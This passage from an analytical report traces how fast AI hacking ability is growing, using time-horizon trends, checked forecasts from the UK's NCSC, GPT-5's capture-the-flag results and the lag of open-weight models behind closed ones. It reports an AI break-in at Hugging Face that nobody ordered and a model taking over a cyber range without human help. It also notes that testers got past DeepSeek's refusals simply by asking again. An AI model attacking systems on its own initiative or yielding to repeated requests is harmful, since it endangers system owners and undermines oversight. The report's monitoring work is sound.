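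The growth rate also depends on how much computation the test allows. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are where new models could show an improvement. For models from the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with a cap of 50 million tokens than with the usual 2.5 million. If the 4.7-month trend steepened by the same proportion, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months, and the horizon would grow about 17-fold in a year.

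With the higher cap, AISI's estimate of the best horizon rose from roughly two hours to 14. Neither figure is very reliable. Fourteen hours is longer than any task in the suite in May, so it is probably an extrapolation. Two hours looks low, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had solved nearly all the eight-hour tasks under the lower cap.

### Forecasts that can be checked

Most surveys of AI experts and forecasters ask about general milestones, such as when AI will match people at most jobs, so their forecasts can't be checked against developments in hacking. The NCSC made two forecasts about hacking that can be checked.

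The first forecast, NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), covered the next two years. It predicted that AI would help attackers most with reconnaissance, social engineering and sorting through stolen data, and hardly at all with lateral movement. It described more advanced uses as unlikely before 2025. The forecast assumed no major breakthrough in AI.

This was a good forecast for most attackers. By 2024, AI-written phishing emails got about as many clicks as emails written by human experts. Even by early 2026, few of the malicious hackers Anthropic had banned used AI for lateral movement.

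The NCSC underestimated how soon AI would help the most capable attackers. It expected AI to give even highly capable states minimal help with lateral movement, but by September 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group was using AI agents to try stolen passwords on one machine after another. The NCSC also thought sophisticated attacks would depend on access to high-quality training data. The Chinese group didn't need any, because it used a commercial model that Anthropic had already trained.

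The second forecast, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, came out in May 2025. It judged that advanced attacks automated from start to finish were "unlikely" by 2027, and that skilled people would have to stay involved. On the scale that British intelligence analysts use, "unlikely" means a chance of about 25–35%.

The NCSC underestimated how soon AI would be able to carry out an advanced attack on its own, but its forecast was about what attackers would do, and it may still turn out to be right about that. Fifteen months later, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level, and by November GPT-6.2 Astra was taking over Zero Energy without human help. But there is still no public case of a criminal or a government leaving an advanced attack entirely to an AI. A person was involved in the extortion attack that Sysdig documented, and nobody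 ordered the Hugging Face break-in.

It was right about the kind of progress to expect. It predicted that the most significant development would probably be AI help with finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, and that AI would improve existing techniques more than create new ones. The attacks that Anthropic described in 2026 fit both predictions.

A hacking competition from the same year shows how quickly a fair description could go out of date. In *GPT-5 at CTFs*, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered OpenAI's GPT-5 in three contests where teams solve security puzzles to find hidden flags. The organisers wrote new puzzles, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers.

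| Contest | GPT-5's place | Share of teams it beat |
|---|---|---|
| ASIS CTF | 25th of 368 | 93% |
| CorCTF | 49th of 474 | 90% |
| snakeCTF | 43rd of 518 | 92% |

In the ASIS contest, GPT-5 finished between the teams ranked third and seventh in the world. In one puzzle, contestants had to recover a secret key from 19 signed messages. The signing method added random noise to hide the key, but the noise contained more zeros than ones, so GPT-5 could work out each bit of the key by combining hundreds of samples. GPT-5 took 35 minutes. Only 32 teams solved the puzzle, and the median team did so almost six hours after the organisers released it. This comparison overstates the difference in speed, since a team may spend those hours asleep or on other puzzles.

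GPT-5 was in the top three for a third of the ASIS contest but finished 25th. It was evidently fast at the puzzles it could solve, and other teams then passed it by solving ones it couldn't. It solved ten puzzles across all three contests.

In November 2025, Reworr and colleagues wrote that AI couldn't yet carry out a full operation alone and needed human guidance to link exploits. A month later, AISI reported that models still struggled with multi-stage attacks. Both statements were fair at the time, but by April 2026 Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones. AISI was surprised again when a model completed Zero Energy much sooner than expected.

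Some forecasts expected developments too early. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues considered it plausible that within five years an attack program could make its own decisions inside a network. In early 2023, the best models could manage only hacking tasks that took an expert less than ten minutes, and the first documented ransomware attack run by an agent came in 2026. Predictions of a catastrophe as soon as models like Mythos Preview existed were also too early. Epoch AI notes that sceptics pointed to GPT-5.5, which seemed about as capable as Mythos Preview on many tests and was released without causing a catastrophe.

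The dated forecasts here are too few to say much about forecasters in general. But since 2024, the clearest errors in forecasting AI's abilities have been underestimates of how fast they would improve, while harm has grown less dramatically than ability.

### How long before anyone can run it

Nobody can recall an open-weight model or enforce safeguards on it, so any attacker can freely use its abilities. Defenders therefore have roughly as long to prepare for a new ability as open-weight models take to match the best closed models. AISI calls this kind of gap an "adaptation buffer".

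In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The best open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 did about as well as February's Claude Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, but only about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November, on cyber ranges. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index and found a similar lag for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

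Open models can also be much cheaper. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attempt at a cyber range cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, compared with about $85 for either Claude model. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

The difference between a four-month and a seven-month lag could matter a lot. Suppose a software company gets access to a new closed model a month after its release, takes two months to find and fix vulnerabilities in its software, and needs another two to get customers to install the patches. If attackers get a comparable open model seven months after the release, the company finishes two months before they have it, but if the lag is four months, it finishes a month after. A company without access to the closed model can't use it to search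 its code during the lag.

AISI warned that the July estimate didn't show whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study of a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave good reason in July to doubt that they would. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 built no exploits that let it run any code it chose, while the best models built them for an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities. But Kimi K3 did complete The Last Ones, which no model had done before April, in one of its ten attempts.

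In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's next model, whose weights came out in November, matched a leading closed model from June on three new ranges with stronger defences. AISI concluded that the lag between open and closed models had "broadly held". Open models have therefore repeated the spring jump, at least at attacking simulated networks. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

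GPT-6 Astra, which beat Zero Energy, came out on 3 September. If open-weight models keep trailing closed ones by four to seven months, one of similar ability will appear between January and April 2027. This is only an extrapolation, and an advance that depends on a new training method or a huge amount of computation might take longer to copy. The lag doesn't guarantee safety in the meantime, because attackers can use closed models through jailbreaks and stolen accounts.

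### Abilities without a trend

These trends cover only part of the first of the three abilities, finding and using ways into a system. Most of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index measure exploit writing. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code, so it looked at the number of serious vulnerabilities that 21 large organisations had disclosed. That number was 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, just after Mythos Preview became available to selected companies.

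That rise may be due as much to funding as to the model's ability. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million worth of free use, and older models might have found many of the same vulnerabilities if somebody had paid for the search. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already scanned their code with several AI tools before Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in it and raised four false alarms.

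Deception has no comparable trend. AISI has studied persuasion and fraud separately from hacking, and the phishing trials of 2023 and 2024 differed too much to show one. A time horizon would also be a strange measure of deception. The attacker behind the XZ Utils backdoor took more than two years, but much of that was waiting, which isn't difficult for a machine.

There seems to be no trend data on AI's ability to repurpose hardware. Such data would be hard to collect, because measuring a time horizon requires estimating how long a task takes a human expert, and nobody can do that for a use of a device that no one has thought of yet.
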